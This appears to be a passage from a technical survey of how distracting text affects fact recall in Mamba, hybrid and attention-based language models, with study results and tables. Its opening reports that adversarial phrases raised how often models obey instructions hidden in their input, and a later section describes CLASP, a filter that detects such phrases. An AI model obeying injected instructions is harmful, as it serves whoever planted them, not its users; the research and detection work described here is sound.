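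A second test, more relevant to hybrids, measures how often a model obeys an instruction hidden in its input. When text like the harmful phrases preceded the instruction, the rate rose from 49% to 74% for Jamba and from 40% to 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell from 27% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Jamba's larger increase could mean that its recurrent layers lose the original task, but the test doesn't measure memory, and the models also differ in size and training.

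### Has the state really lost the abstract?

The argument that a phrase can overwrite the state is based on decay. If at most a fraction ρ of the state survives each token, at most ρ^L survives a phrase of L tokens. With ρ = 0.3, less than 0.1% remains after six tokens. Le Mercier and colleagues show that the last token can then outweigh everything the state held before.

However, the same argument applies to ordinary text, because Mamba's decay factor is below one at every token. A harmful phrase would need an unusually low ρ. The researchers found six-token strings that left the first layer's state almost the same with and without the preceding abstract (a cosine similarity of 0.997). But most of these strings harmed the answers less than phrases in normal language did. Clearing the first layer is evidently not enough, and later layers may still hold the facts.

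Le Mercier and colleagues therefore looked at the middle of the network. They measured the size of each block's output at the token after the phrase. In blocks 28 to 37, larger outputs correlated with lower scores. For block 29, they report a correlation of −0.97 across eight conditions (the seven phrases and no phrase).

This figure seems to predate their correction. The program had wrongly given a score of zero to the phrase with the largest output, 12.06 compared with 9.49 for no phrase. With scores averaged over the four settings, the correlation is −0.86 if that phrase counts as zero and only about −0.2 with its corrected score. A further experiment supports a link between these outputs and the harm, but the researchers acknowledge that it also changed other things.

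The warning and the reminder offer another clue. The next table shows Mamba's scores, leaving out the phrase that the program had misread.

| Added instruction | No phrase | Average over six phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Warning at the start | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Reminder before the questions | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The reminder comes after the phrase and the filler and contains only the abstract's title, so it can't restore facts that the state no longer holds. If it does help, at least part of the harm comes from how the model reads its memory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the phrases erase that memory. The gain from 0.08 to 0.15 is only about 3.6 points of accuracy, so a larger test would have to confirm it.

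### Detecting the phrases

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a filter that checks a document before another model reads it. CLASP runs the text through Mamba and passes features of the block outputs at each token to a set of decision trees, which label the token as harmful or harmless. The researchers tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with harmful phrases, and one with harmless phrases of similar form in the same places.

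CLASP reached an F1 score of 99.3% for whole documents. F1 combines the share of harmful documents detected with the share of alarms that were correct. On groups of phrases unlike those in training, the document score fell to 91.6%, and the score for single tokens was 79.2%. CLASP processes about 1,000 tokens per second, so an average résumé takes little more than a second.

The same score would mean less in normal use, where harmful documents are rare. A third of the test documents contained a harmful phrase. If only one in a thousand did, wrongly flagging even 1% of the harmless ones would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

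The CLASP filter may partly recognise a style of text, whether or not that text damages the model's memory. One of its harmful examples has the same form as the phrase that scored zero because of a program error.

### Random and chosen noise on the same scale

Random tokens and chosen phrases can both reduce recall, and their effects can be compared by the size of the state updates they cause. This means measuring what share of each stored fact remains after the inserted text and how much the text itself adds to the state. *LongMamba* (2025) calculates a single token's contribution by unrolling the update, much as You and colleagues did for their table of weights. The published results for random tokens and for harmful phrases don't include this calculation, so they can be compared only roughly.

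A 15-token phrase would need an average step size about 100 times that of RoBench25's 1,600 tokens of filler to remove as much by decay. This is possible, since the range of step sizes with which Gu and Dao start training spans a factor of 100. But in the channels that hold the abstract, the phrase's step sizes would have to be near the top of that range while the filler's stayed near the bottom.

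A model could learn this from ordinary text. Earlier facts usually stop being useful where one document ends and another begins, so large steps at such boundaries would improve the model's predictions. A phrase that looks like a boundary could then clear the state regardless of its meaning. Consistent with this, a phrase announcing the loss of the earlier text lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, and a matching phrase with the opposite meaning lowered it by 5.4. With 240 questions per phrase, though, neither drop is far outside what chance could produce. Random tokens don't look like a boundary, so any harm they do would have to come from how many there are.

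Yarden and colleagues' method of copying step sizes between runs could show whether a harmful phrase lowers accuracy through the state update or by changing how the model reads or uses its memory. Researchers would give the phrase's tokens the small step sizes of harmless text. If accuracy recovered, the harm would come from the state update. Polarization allows a second test, because no token can clear an entry that always keeps everything. Such an entry would protect a stored fact from decay, but a phrase could still interfere by writing a large value beside the fact.

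## Hybrid models: what attention keeps and what the recurrent state keeps

In tests by Le Mercier and colleagues, phrases that harmed Mamba's recall had no effect on Jamba, a hybrid with both attention and Mamba layers. Several large open-weight models of 2026 are also hybrids of attention and recurrent layers. In a hybrid, the attention layers keep a growing list of keys and values (the KV cache), while the recurrent layers keep a fixed-size state of the same text. The harm that noise in the recurrent state does to recall therefore depends on which of these two memories the model uses to look up a fact.

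### Hybrids in use

The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters in which one attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The team kept some attention layers because they can retrieve a single earlier token directly, which is difficult for any fixed-size memory.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer from the needle tests above. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. He calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter hybrid described in the paper *Kimi Linear*. He also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from another developer, as a hybrid with KDA.

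*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) introduces NVIDIA's newest hybrids, which have 120 and 30 billion parameters and started from the weights of Nemotron 3 models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the Nemotron 3 family as mostly Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers. The mixture-of-experts layers don't carry information between tokens.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
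|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, sparse in the final version |
| Kimi K3 | KDA | 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | KDA | 24 of 93, sparse |
| Nemotron 3 family | Mamba-2 | a few |

In a sparse attention layer, each token attends to only some earlier tokens. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small scoring network called the indexer averages the keys in each block of four tokens and selects up to 512 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. That is about 0.2% of a million-token text.

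A noise token in the same block as a fact also enters the average, which could make the indexer miss the fact. The Qwen team reduces this risk by training the indexer to match the highest attention weight in each block, so one important token can still give its block a high score.

### Retrieval in very long texts

The Qwen team compared the full and sparse versions on RULER and on MRCR, a test from OpenAI. MRCR places several nearly identical requests in a long conversation, such as repeated requests for a poem on one subject, and asks the model for the reply to a particular one. When there are eight such requests, the other seven act as distractors.

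| Test | Length in tokens | Full attention in 1 layer of 4 | Sparse attention in 1 layer of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER | 128K to 256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER | 256K to 512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER | 512K to 1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
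| MRCR, 8 needles | 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Between 256K and 512K tokens, MRCR scores drop by more than 50 points in both versions, while RULER scores hardly change. Returning one of the eight replies at random would score about 12.5 points, so little reliable recall remains at a million tokens. The last stage of continued pretraining used sequences of 256K tokens, so unfamiliar length is probably part of the cause. But the RULER tests also exceeded that length, so MRCR's similar distractors seem to make unfamiliar length much more harmful.

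Sparse attention did better than full attention at the longest lengths, possibly because noise tokens outside the selection can't take attention weight away from the correct token. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect. It also includes no model without recurrent layers, so it can't show whether those layers help or harm retrieval.

Training can greatly change such scores. After NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on software tasks with 256K-token sequences, its RULER score at a million tokens had fallen to 33.5. Training on another 9 billion tokens brought it back up to 81.0. The recurrent state stayed the same size throughout, so its size didn't cause the low score.

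### Removing one memory at a time

These scores come from intact models, with both memories available. To separate the two, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, stopped each model between reading the context and reading the question. They saved the KV cache and the recurrent state, then let the model continue with both, only the cache, or only the state. All layers still processed the question normally, so the conditions differed only in what the model carried over from the context.

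The tests covered nine hybrids. In Qwen3.5, attention layers alternate with recurrent ones, while in Falcon-H1 every block runs attention and Mamba side by side. In one task, the model received a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and had to give the value of one key. In another, it received an instruction to answer only in a certain language, followed by an ordinary question in English. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

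| Model | Dictionary: both memories | Dictionary: cache only | Dictionary: state only | Language: both memories | Language: cache only | Language: state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 89 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 8 | 83 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100 | 64 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 | 85 | 0 | 96 | 25 | 41 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 99 | 94 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 77 |
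| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 72 |
| Jamba2-3B | 59 | 77 | 0 | 63 | 7 | 55 |

No model retrieved a dictionary value with only the recurrent state. Nor did any model correctly name the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10 words, except Falcon-H1-34B, which got 2% right.

A software fault could have produced these zeros. Most public implementations of hybrid layers ignore a restored recurrent state, without an error message, when the question arrives as one chunk of several tokens. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked for each model that the restored state changed the output. In one model it changed nothing until they fed in the question token by token. The language results are further evidence that the state reached the models.

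The zeros are also below chance. Each of the smaller Qwen and Falcon models answered 600 dictionary questions, and a model that picked a random value from the dictionary each time would have got 20 to 40 right. Losing only the pairing of keys and values wouldn't explain this. Either the models couldn't name the stored values at all, or they answered in a form that the scoring, which looked only at the first word, counted as wrong.

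### Why the state fails at exact recall

Limited state capacity is unlikely to explain the failure, because the failure persisted with shorter dictionaries and lists. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the state in Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers is 128 by 128, and a matrix of that size can hold 128 key-value pairs if the keys are perpendicular. Pure Gated DeltaNet models recalled most of the facts hidden in essays of about 4,000 tokens, so the update rule can store a fact.

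A hybrid may never learn to store these pairs in its recurrent state. During training, its attention layers can look up any earlier token exactly, so the recurrent layers gain little from storing the pairs too. Alternatively, the state may hold some of them, but the model can't read them out properly while its attention cache is empty. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that removing one memory puts the model in an unnatural condition.

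One experiment tested what each part of a hybrid model keeps by combining the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The model read the two contexts separately. Each had its own language instruction and its own dictionary, and the dictionaries gave different values for the same key. In all nine models, the value always came from the cache. The language usually followed the recurrent state, in 98% to 100% of cases for the two small Qwen models, Falcon-H1-3B and Kimi Linear, but in only about 71% for Falcon-H1-34B.

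The swap is also the most direct test of noise in a hybrid's state. The recurrent state came from a context that paired the queried key with a wrong value, like a look-alike distractor, but the answer never changed. This shows that, at least in short contexts, an intact attention cache can keep wrong pairs in the recurrent state from affecting recall. The state may still have held values that attention outweighed.

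Jamba2-3B behaved unusually without its recurrent state. Its dictionary score rose from 59% to 77%, possibly because the state had been interfering with the lookup, but its list score fell from 79% to 40%. Afendulev and colleagues give no error margins for this model.

### Instructions may be more exposed than facts

With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language specified in the context, but it almost never answered in that language. Following the instruction depended on the recurrent state. If this is generally true, noise in a long text might barely affect a hybrid's recall of facts but still make it less likely to follow instructions.

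Nobody has yet shown that filler makes a language instruction fade in a hybrid model. Afendulev and colleagues put no filler between the context and the question, so their experiments measure what attention and the recurrent state each carry over a short distance. To test for fading, researchers could add filler after a language instruction, then run the model with both memories and with the recurrent state alone. Le Mercier and colleagues found that Jamba obeyed hidden instructions more often after certain phrases, although its recall was intact. This result is consistent with fading but could have other causes.

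### "Sleep" and "sunlight"

Afendulev and colleagues also tested what the recurrent state retains about individual words. They gave models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket, tired, night, snore, nap" and asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. Psychologists use lists like these to produce false memories in people. With both attention and the recurrent state, every model correctly answered no every time. The next table shows how often the models answered yes when they had only the recurrent state.

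| Model | Related word, not in list | Unrelated word, not in list | Word in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

Most of these models rarely answered yes to unrelated words, which rules out a general habit of answering yes. Their state evidently retained the subject of the list. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state preserves the words' semantic field but not their identity. That is slightly too strong, because several models answered yes much more often to words that were actually in the list. The difference was 27 points in Falcon-H1-3B, so some information about individual words must have survived.

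The second trap uses compound words. The list contains "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question is whether it contains "sunlight". For comparison, some lists contain only one of the two parts. The percentages again give the share of yes answers from the recurrent state alone.

| Model | Both parts in list | First part only | Second part only | Unrelated word | Whole word in list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
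| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 20 | 59 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 15 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 75 | 61 | 48 | 68 | 96 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 15 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 39 |

The intact models made this error at most 2% of the time. With only the recurrent state, four of the six models answered yes about twice as often when both parts were present as when only one was. Afendulev and colleagues infer that the state retains the parts of a word but loses the link between them. The largest Qwen model they tested doesn't fit this account, because it answered yes just as often with one part present as with both. Falcon-H1-7B answered yes to 68% of unrelated words, so its 75% rate mostly reflects a general tendency to answer yes.

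Some of these errors also occurred with only the attention cache, when Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of the related words in the first test and 31% of the compounds in the second. The recurrent state therefore can't be the only source of false recognition in this model, and removing either memory may cause some of it. The smallest Qwen model made no such errors with only the cache.

Interference in an additive memory would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the memory stores the same "seen" signal for each of the nine words in the first list, each under its own key, and related words have keys that overlap by 0.3. Reading the memory with a word from the list then gives 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4. The absent "sleep" gives 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and an unrelated word gives about zero. If "sunlight" has an overlap of 0.5 with both "sunflower" and "moonlight", it gives 1.0, as much as a listed word with no related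 words in the list. Attention can distinguish listed words from absent ones because it compares the question with each stored key separately, so the best match for "sleep" is only 0.3.

This is only an illustration, since the study didn't measure the keys, but it suggests which noise would be worst for a model that had to rely on its state. Filler on the same subject as the question could make the model output a fact that isn't in the text, whereas unrelated filler would mostly make it lose stored facts.

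### Hybrids trained on retrieval alone

Released hybrids differ in data and training as well as design. For a fairer comparison, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievit*, trained transformers, Mamba models and hybrids, all with 150 to 160 million parameters, on two synthetic tasks. Some hybrids had one attention layer after every one to four Mamba layers, while others ran attention and Mamba in parallel.

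In the first task, n-gram retrieval, the model reads up to 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 30. It is then given two adjacent tokens from that sequence and must return the three that followed them. The hybrids needed about a tenth as many examples as the pure Mamba models to reach 95% accuracy, and the best hybrids also learned faster than the transformer. Even one attention layer after every four Mamba layers made a large difference.

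State size doesn't explain the hybrids' advantage. They used the smallest state in the study, while pure Mamba models with four times as many state entries per channel still did worse than the transformer. On sequences ten times longer than those in training, the hybrids also lost much less accuracy than a transformer with rotary position encoding. Hybrids with fewer attention layers handled the extra length better.

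Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained models on sequences in which the queried pair of tokens occurred only once, then tested them on sequences that repeated the pair up to ten times, each time with a different continuation. With ten copies, these distractors and their continuations filled half of the sequence. The researchers counted any of the continuations as correct.

Mamba-2 often failed to return any of the continuations. The hybrids with alternating layers made the fewest errors, fewer even than the transformer, and chose about evenly among the copies. When the query came before the sequence, Mamba-2 chose the last copy more than 80% of the time.

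Pantazopoulos and colleagues regard the even choice as a strength, since it shows no bias towards a position. It could be a weakness in a document where the latest of ten values is a correction, because a model that chooses evenly would return the correction only 10% of the time. Mamba-2's bias towards the last copy would help in that case, but it would hurt if the last copy were the distraction. The attention layers make the model more likely to find a stored continuation, but they don't help it identify the one the user needs.

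The ranking reverses on the second task, position retrieval. The model reads 200 different tokens in random order, then one of them again, and must output its position. The transformer with rotary encoding learned this from about 7 million examples and the hybrids from about 12 million, while the pure SSMs did not learn it within the limit of 20 million. Models with Mamba layers first learned the positions near the start and end, much like the pattern Airlangga and colleagues found in pretrained models. So adding attention layers doesn't remove every weakness of recurrent layers.

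The pure SSMs may have failed partly because of how they were trained. The researchers tried three learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and Okpekpe and Orvieto had found that Mamba can succeed at a few learning rates and fail at most others.

### When attention covers only a window

Attention can correct a recall failure only if the fact is still in its cache. Some designs keep the cache small by limiting it to a window of recent tokens, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues did in a hybrid version of Gated DeltaNet-2. Its recurrent layers compress the long history, and attention handles exact lookups only within the window. A fact older than the window can reach the answer through the recurrent state or through information that later tokens passed on within their own windows. Decay, interference and overwriting then affect recall again, much as in a pure recurrent model.

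Sparse attention avoids this risk. Raschka points out that in K3.1 Pro, a token the indexer leaves out at one step is still available at the next. But the model can miss a fact if the indexer doesn't select it when the question arrives, and the swap experiment gives little reason to expect the recurrent state to supply it.

*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found that training with larger attention windows made several kinds of hybrid worse on long contexts. This is likely because a wide window already covers most of the lookups in the training text, so the layers responsible for older text are trained less on recalling it. Randomly varying the window size during training improved hybrids with Gated DeltaNet.

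This matters for anyone who shortens the cache of a trained model to save memory. A hybrid that was trained only with full attention probably never learned to keep exact facts in its state. If so, it would lose facts outside the new window even in text without noise. Afendulev and colleagues removed the cache for the whole context, so the effect of removing only the older part still needs to be tested.

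### How averages hide a dependence on few layers

Eight of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers use attention. Exact recall failed when Afendulev and colleagues kept the model's full recurrent state but only the lower half of its attention cache. It succeeded when they kept the full cache but only the lower half of the recurrent state. Recall therefore depended on the cache of at most four layers, which no test of the intact model would reveal.

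General benchmarks are even less informative. The Qwen team trained a transformer and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid on the same data, and the hybrid averaged 53.81 over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.87 for the transformer. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, but none tests retrieval from a long text. The team also found that leaving position encoding out of the attention layers made little difference during pretraining, but after the later training stages, the version without it was much more likely to generate text endlessly.

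Hybrid models have so few attention layers that each one needs to work well. *What Broke & Why* describes a known inefficiency, the attention sink, where a head puts much of its weight on the first token of the text. In its example, the first token received 46.7% of the attention, and a gate on each head's output reduced this to 4.8%. A head has to put its weight somewhere even when it finds nothing relevant, and the gate gives it another way to contribute nothing. Qwen3.5 uses this gate in its attention layers.

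A needle test could also miss the opposite problem, a lost recurrent state. If serving software silently dropped the state, as some public implementations do, Qwen3.5-4B would still find 89% of dictionary values but would follow almost no language instructions. Services often restore saved memory. Moonshot AI, for example, says its service reuses stored results for more than 90% of the input in coding work, and that KDA required a new caching method. Nothing suggests that this method drops the state, but testing whether the model still follows earlier instructions would detect such a fault sooner than testing recall.

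All this evidence comes from benchmarks and laboratory interventions, and none of it documents a failure in ordinary use traced to noise in the recurrent state. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the surrounding software leaves out earlier reasoning text, but it doesn't attribute this to the recurrent layers. Users of a hosted model would find it hard to establish such a cause because they can't swap the model's caches or inspect its state, so a lack of published cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

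## Attention-based models and distractors that resemble the fact

Attention protected recall in hybrids and also did very well in the synthetic noise tests. Pythia, for instance, still scored 99.99 when You and colleagues added keys that shared a token. But the synthetic tests mostly used models trained on recall itself, and each question repeated a stored key exactly. In ordinary text, a question may be worded differently from the fact that answers it, and an irrelevant passage may match the question just as well. Four studies from 2026 tested attention-based models under conditions closer to these, and all found losses.

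### A limit on finding one fact among many

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derived a limit on how reliably attention can pick out one fact among N distractors. They assume that the fact's match score is at most γ, and that each distractor's score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A temperature τ sets how strongly the softmax favours the highest score. If the fact's weight falls below a threshold ρ, the model's accuracy is at most a_0, which could be chance level. The accuracy A_N then obeys

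A_N ≤ a_0 + (1 − a_0) Φ(b/σ)^N, where b = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here b is the score at which a single distractor can reduce the fact's weight below ρ. Φ(b/σ) is the probability that one distractor scores less than b, so its Nth power is the probability that all N do.

Suppose that ρ is 0.5, which makes b equal to γ, and that a_0 is zero. If γ is 3σ, accuracy can't exceed 87% with 100 distractors or 26% with 1,000. To keep the limit constant as N increases, γ only has to grow slowly, roughly as σ√(2 log N). A limit of 90% requires a γ of 3.7σ with 1,000 distractors and 5.2σ with a million. A model that scores the right entry slightly higher can therefore tolerate many more distractors, and the formula doesn't show that attention must fail at practical lengths.

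N also includes only distractors that score about as high as the fact or higher. If the fact scores 8, τ is 1 and 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0, the fact gets 75% of the attention weight. If 20 distractors also score 8, the fact gets only 5%.

Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The measured attention scores weren't normally distributed, and with 100 distractor sentences they weren't independent. The highest distractor score was still close to the predicted √(2 log N) in five of six cases. That score is relative to the other distractors, not to the fact, and Gemma answered all 30 questions correctly.

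### Sentences identical except for the number

In a related test, a model (apparently Gemma-3-4B-IT) had to find a secret code stated in one sentence among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences. Accuracy was 100% when the distractors were unrelated filler or gave codes with a different label, such as "backup code". It fell to 0%, 7% and 0%, respectively, when the distractors repeated the sentence stating the secret code and changed only the number.

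The question probably had no identifiable answer, which would explain the apparent collapse of attention. If 21 sentences each give a different number for the same secret code, even perfect recall of all of them would not identify the correct one. Boesch and Wee avoided this problem in their test with reused keys by making the first value the correct one.

A follow-up test supports this interpretation. Ghaffari and colleagues used 50 distractors in every trial, varied how many were near-identical, and ran 15 trials for each number. The last column below shows the accuracy of picking at random among the matching codes.

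| Near-identical distractors | Measured accuracy | Random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The model gave 26 correct answers in the 120 trials with near-identical distractors, where random picking would give about 22. One would expect a similar score from a model that finds the matching sentences but has no way to choose between them.

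### Questions that do have an answer

Another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. They gave 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and asked about one fictional character, for example which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon. Only one record contained the answer. Both models are widely assumed to be transformers, though their developers haven't published the designs.

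| Other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated notes | 100% | 100% |
| Different kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| Same sentence form, different characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same sentence form, characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

The models made real errors, but only a few. Claude got four of 36 answers wrong (88.9% accuracy), not counting the 35% of its calls that failed for technical reasons. Records with the same surname barely reduced recall, although they resemble the keys with a shared last token that lowered Mamba's score by 34 points. The attention-based models are far larger than that Mamba model, so the difference is only weak evidence about architecture.

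GPT-4.1 gave three wrong answers in the whole experiment. It cited the correct record each time, so it had evidently located the fact.

Accuracy fell more clearly with much longer texts. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each required two paragraphs, which the researchers hid among others. Its accuracy was 66% at about 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. The researchers then used a keyword search to keep only the 16 best-matching paragraphs out of about 3,700. For the 79 questions where the search kept both required paragraphs, accuracy was 71% with the short selection and 59% with the full text. Both versions contained the required paragraphs, so the extra text must have made it harder for the model to use them. Over all 100 questions, the search improved accuracy by only two points, because it often discarded a paragraph that the model needed.

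### Heads that admit irrelevant text

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside attention-based models for the source of such losses. When they put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the raw score of "Berlin" dropped by 1.1, even though the added sentence offers no competing answer.

They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the smaller GPT-2 XL. For each attention head, they calculated an intrusion score:

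s(h) = average of a_h × max(0, c_h − c'_h)

Here a_h is the head's attention to the irrelevant text from the last position, where the model predicts the answer. The head's direct contribution to the correct answer's score is c_h without the irrelevant text and c'_h with it. A head therefore scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the correct answer's score when that text is present.

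Unlike intrusion heads, retrieval heads help the model use a relevant passage by attending to the answer's position in it and raising the answer's score. Depending on the model, three to six heads ranked in the top 20 on both the intrusion and retrieval measures. Kukreja and colleagues excluded retrieval heads and then chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of its heads.

The intrusion heads promoted words from the irrelevant text, but that text did almost nothing directly to suppress the right answer. "Berlin" lost support mainly because the heads contributed less from the question. Part of the reason may be that attention weight on the irrelevant text leaves less for the rest of the text.

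The researchers then blocked attention from the last position to the context in these heads and left all other heads unchanged. Averaged over four tasks, this mask recovered 56.9% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking the top 20 heads without excluding retrieval heads recovered only 30.5%, so excluding them helped. When the context included a helpful passage, masking intrusion heads did much less harm than masking retrieval heads.

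Results vary widely around the average. On HotpotQA, which requires two supporting passages, adding eight irrelevant passages reduced Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four irrelevant passages, accuracy was 44% with or without the mask. For PubMedQA, a medical test, the main results give a recovery of 63.3%, but an appendix gives 45.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%.

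The proposed mechanism may also explain only part of the recovery. On the simple facts used to find the heads, irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's score in Llama by 1.5 to 1.9, and the ten-head mask restored only about 0.01 of that. Something else may contribute to the recovery in the longer tasks, where the distractors resemble the evidence more closely.

Kukreja and colleagues also replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a run without distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, but it is weak evidence about where the damage arises because they made the replacement only about two layers before the end of the network, which nearly copied over the answer from the run without distractors.

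### More reasoning doesn't remove the problem

A model that reasons before it answers could in principle notice that a passage is irrelevant. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is a distractor that another language model wrote to resemble the question. The last three columns show how far the average score fell relative to the clean score.

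| Model | Clean score | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
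| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

Lee and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which makes some losses look larger because one very low score pulls it down sharply. The small DeepSeek model's 80.6% loss comes largely from a single tool-use test, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its loss would be 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's would be 29%. Both losses are still large, though newer models may do better.

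Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores most on tasks that required finding information in text. Its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's score fell much further on the same mathematics problems, from 76.0 to 41.4.

Lee and colleagues also sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the question and distractor were in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so input length can't explain the trend. The researchers infer that the models wrongly treat similar distractors as useful information and reason about them. However, the groups mix all three kinds of noise, and hard negatives presumably dominate the groups with the highest similarity. A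 comparison within one kind of noise would better isolate the effect of similarity.

On simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers, Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to the distractor when it answered wrongly. This is consistent with misreading but doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors. An earlier error in the model's processing might have increased its attention to the distractor.

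Training reduced the losses in score. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for quoting the helpful information as well as for correct answers. With hard negatives, this raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 24.6 to 33.4 and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 41.6 to 44.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised the scores to 31.5 and 42.3, so most of the smaller model's gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on noisy examples.

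### Keeping all the evidence and adding conversations

An assistant with a long chat history faces a similar problem, since many old conversations share words with the current question. In *UTILMEM*, a test of conversational memory, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) gave three Qwen3 models every session they needed and then added up to 40 irrelevant ones in random order. Similar distractors shared vocabulary with the evidence. In one example from the test's development, the question was about a runner's training, and the distractor described a robotic rover's 2.5-hour "run".

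Two judge models compared each answer with a reference that a model had written from the evidence alone. A score of 100 means the answer was as good as the reference.

| Model | 10 unrelated sessions | 10 similar sessions | 40 similar sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

The researchers estimated that about two similar sessions were enough to lower the score by a quarter. This estimate probably overstates the harm of the first few distractors. For the starting point of 100, the judge only lightly reworded the reference, so no model had to write a new answer. With distractors present, a new answer could lose points just for choosing different details. Giving the models the same evidence in a different order, without distractors, would show how large this effect is.

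The comparison between similar and unrelated sessions doesn't have this problem. With ten sessions, similarity lowered scores by a further 8 to 19 points. With 40 unrelated sessions, however, the scores were only about 57 to 60, hardly above Qwen3-Max's 57.2 with similar ones. Qing and colleagues conclude that similarity matters more than length, but for their strongest model the difference between similar and unrelated sessions had nearly disappeared with 40 sessions.

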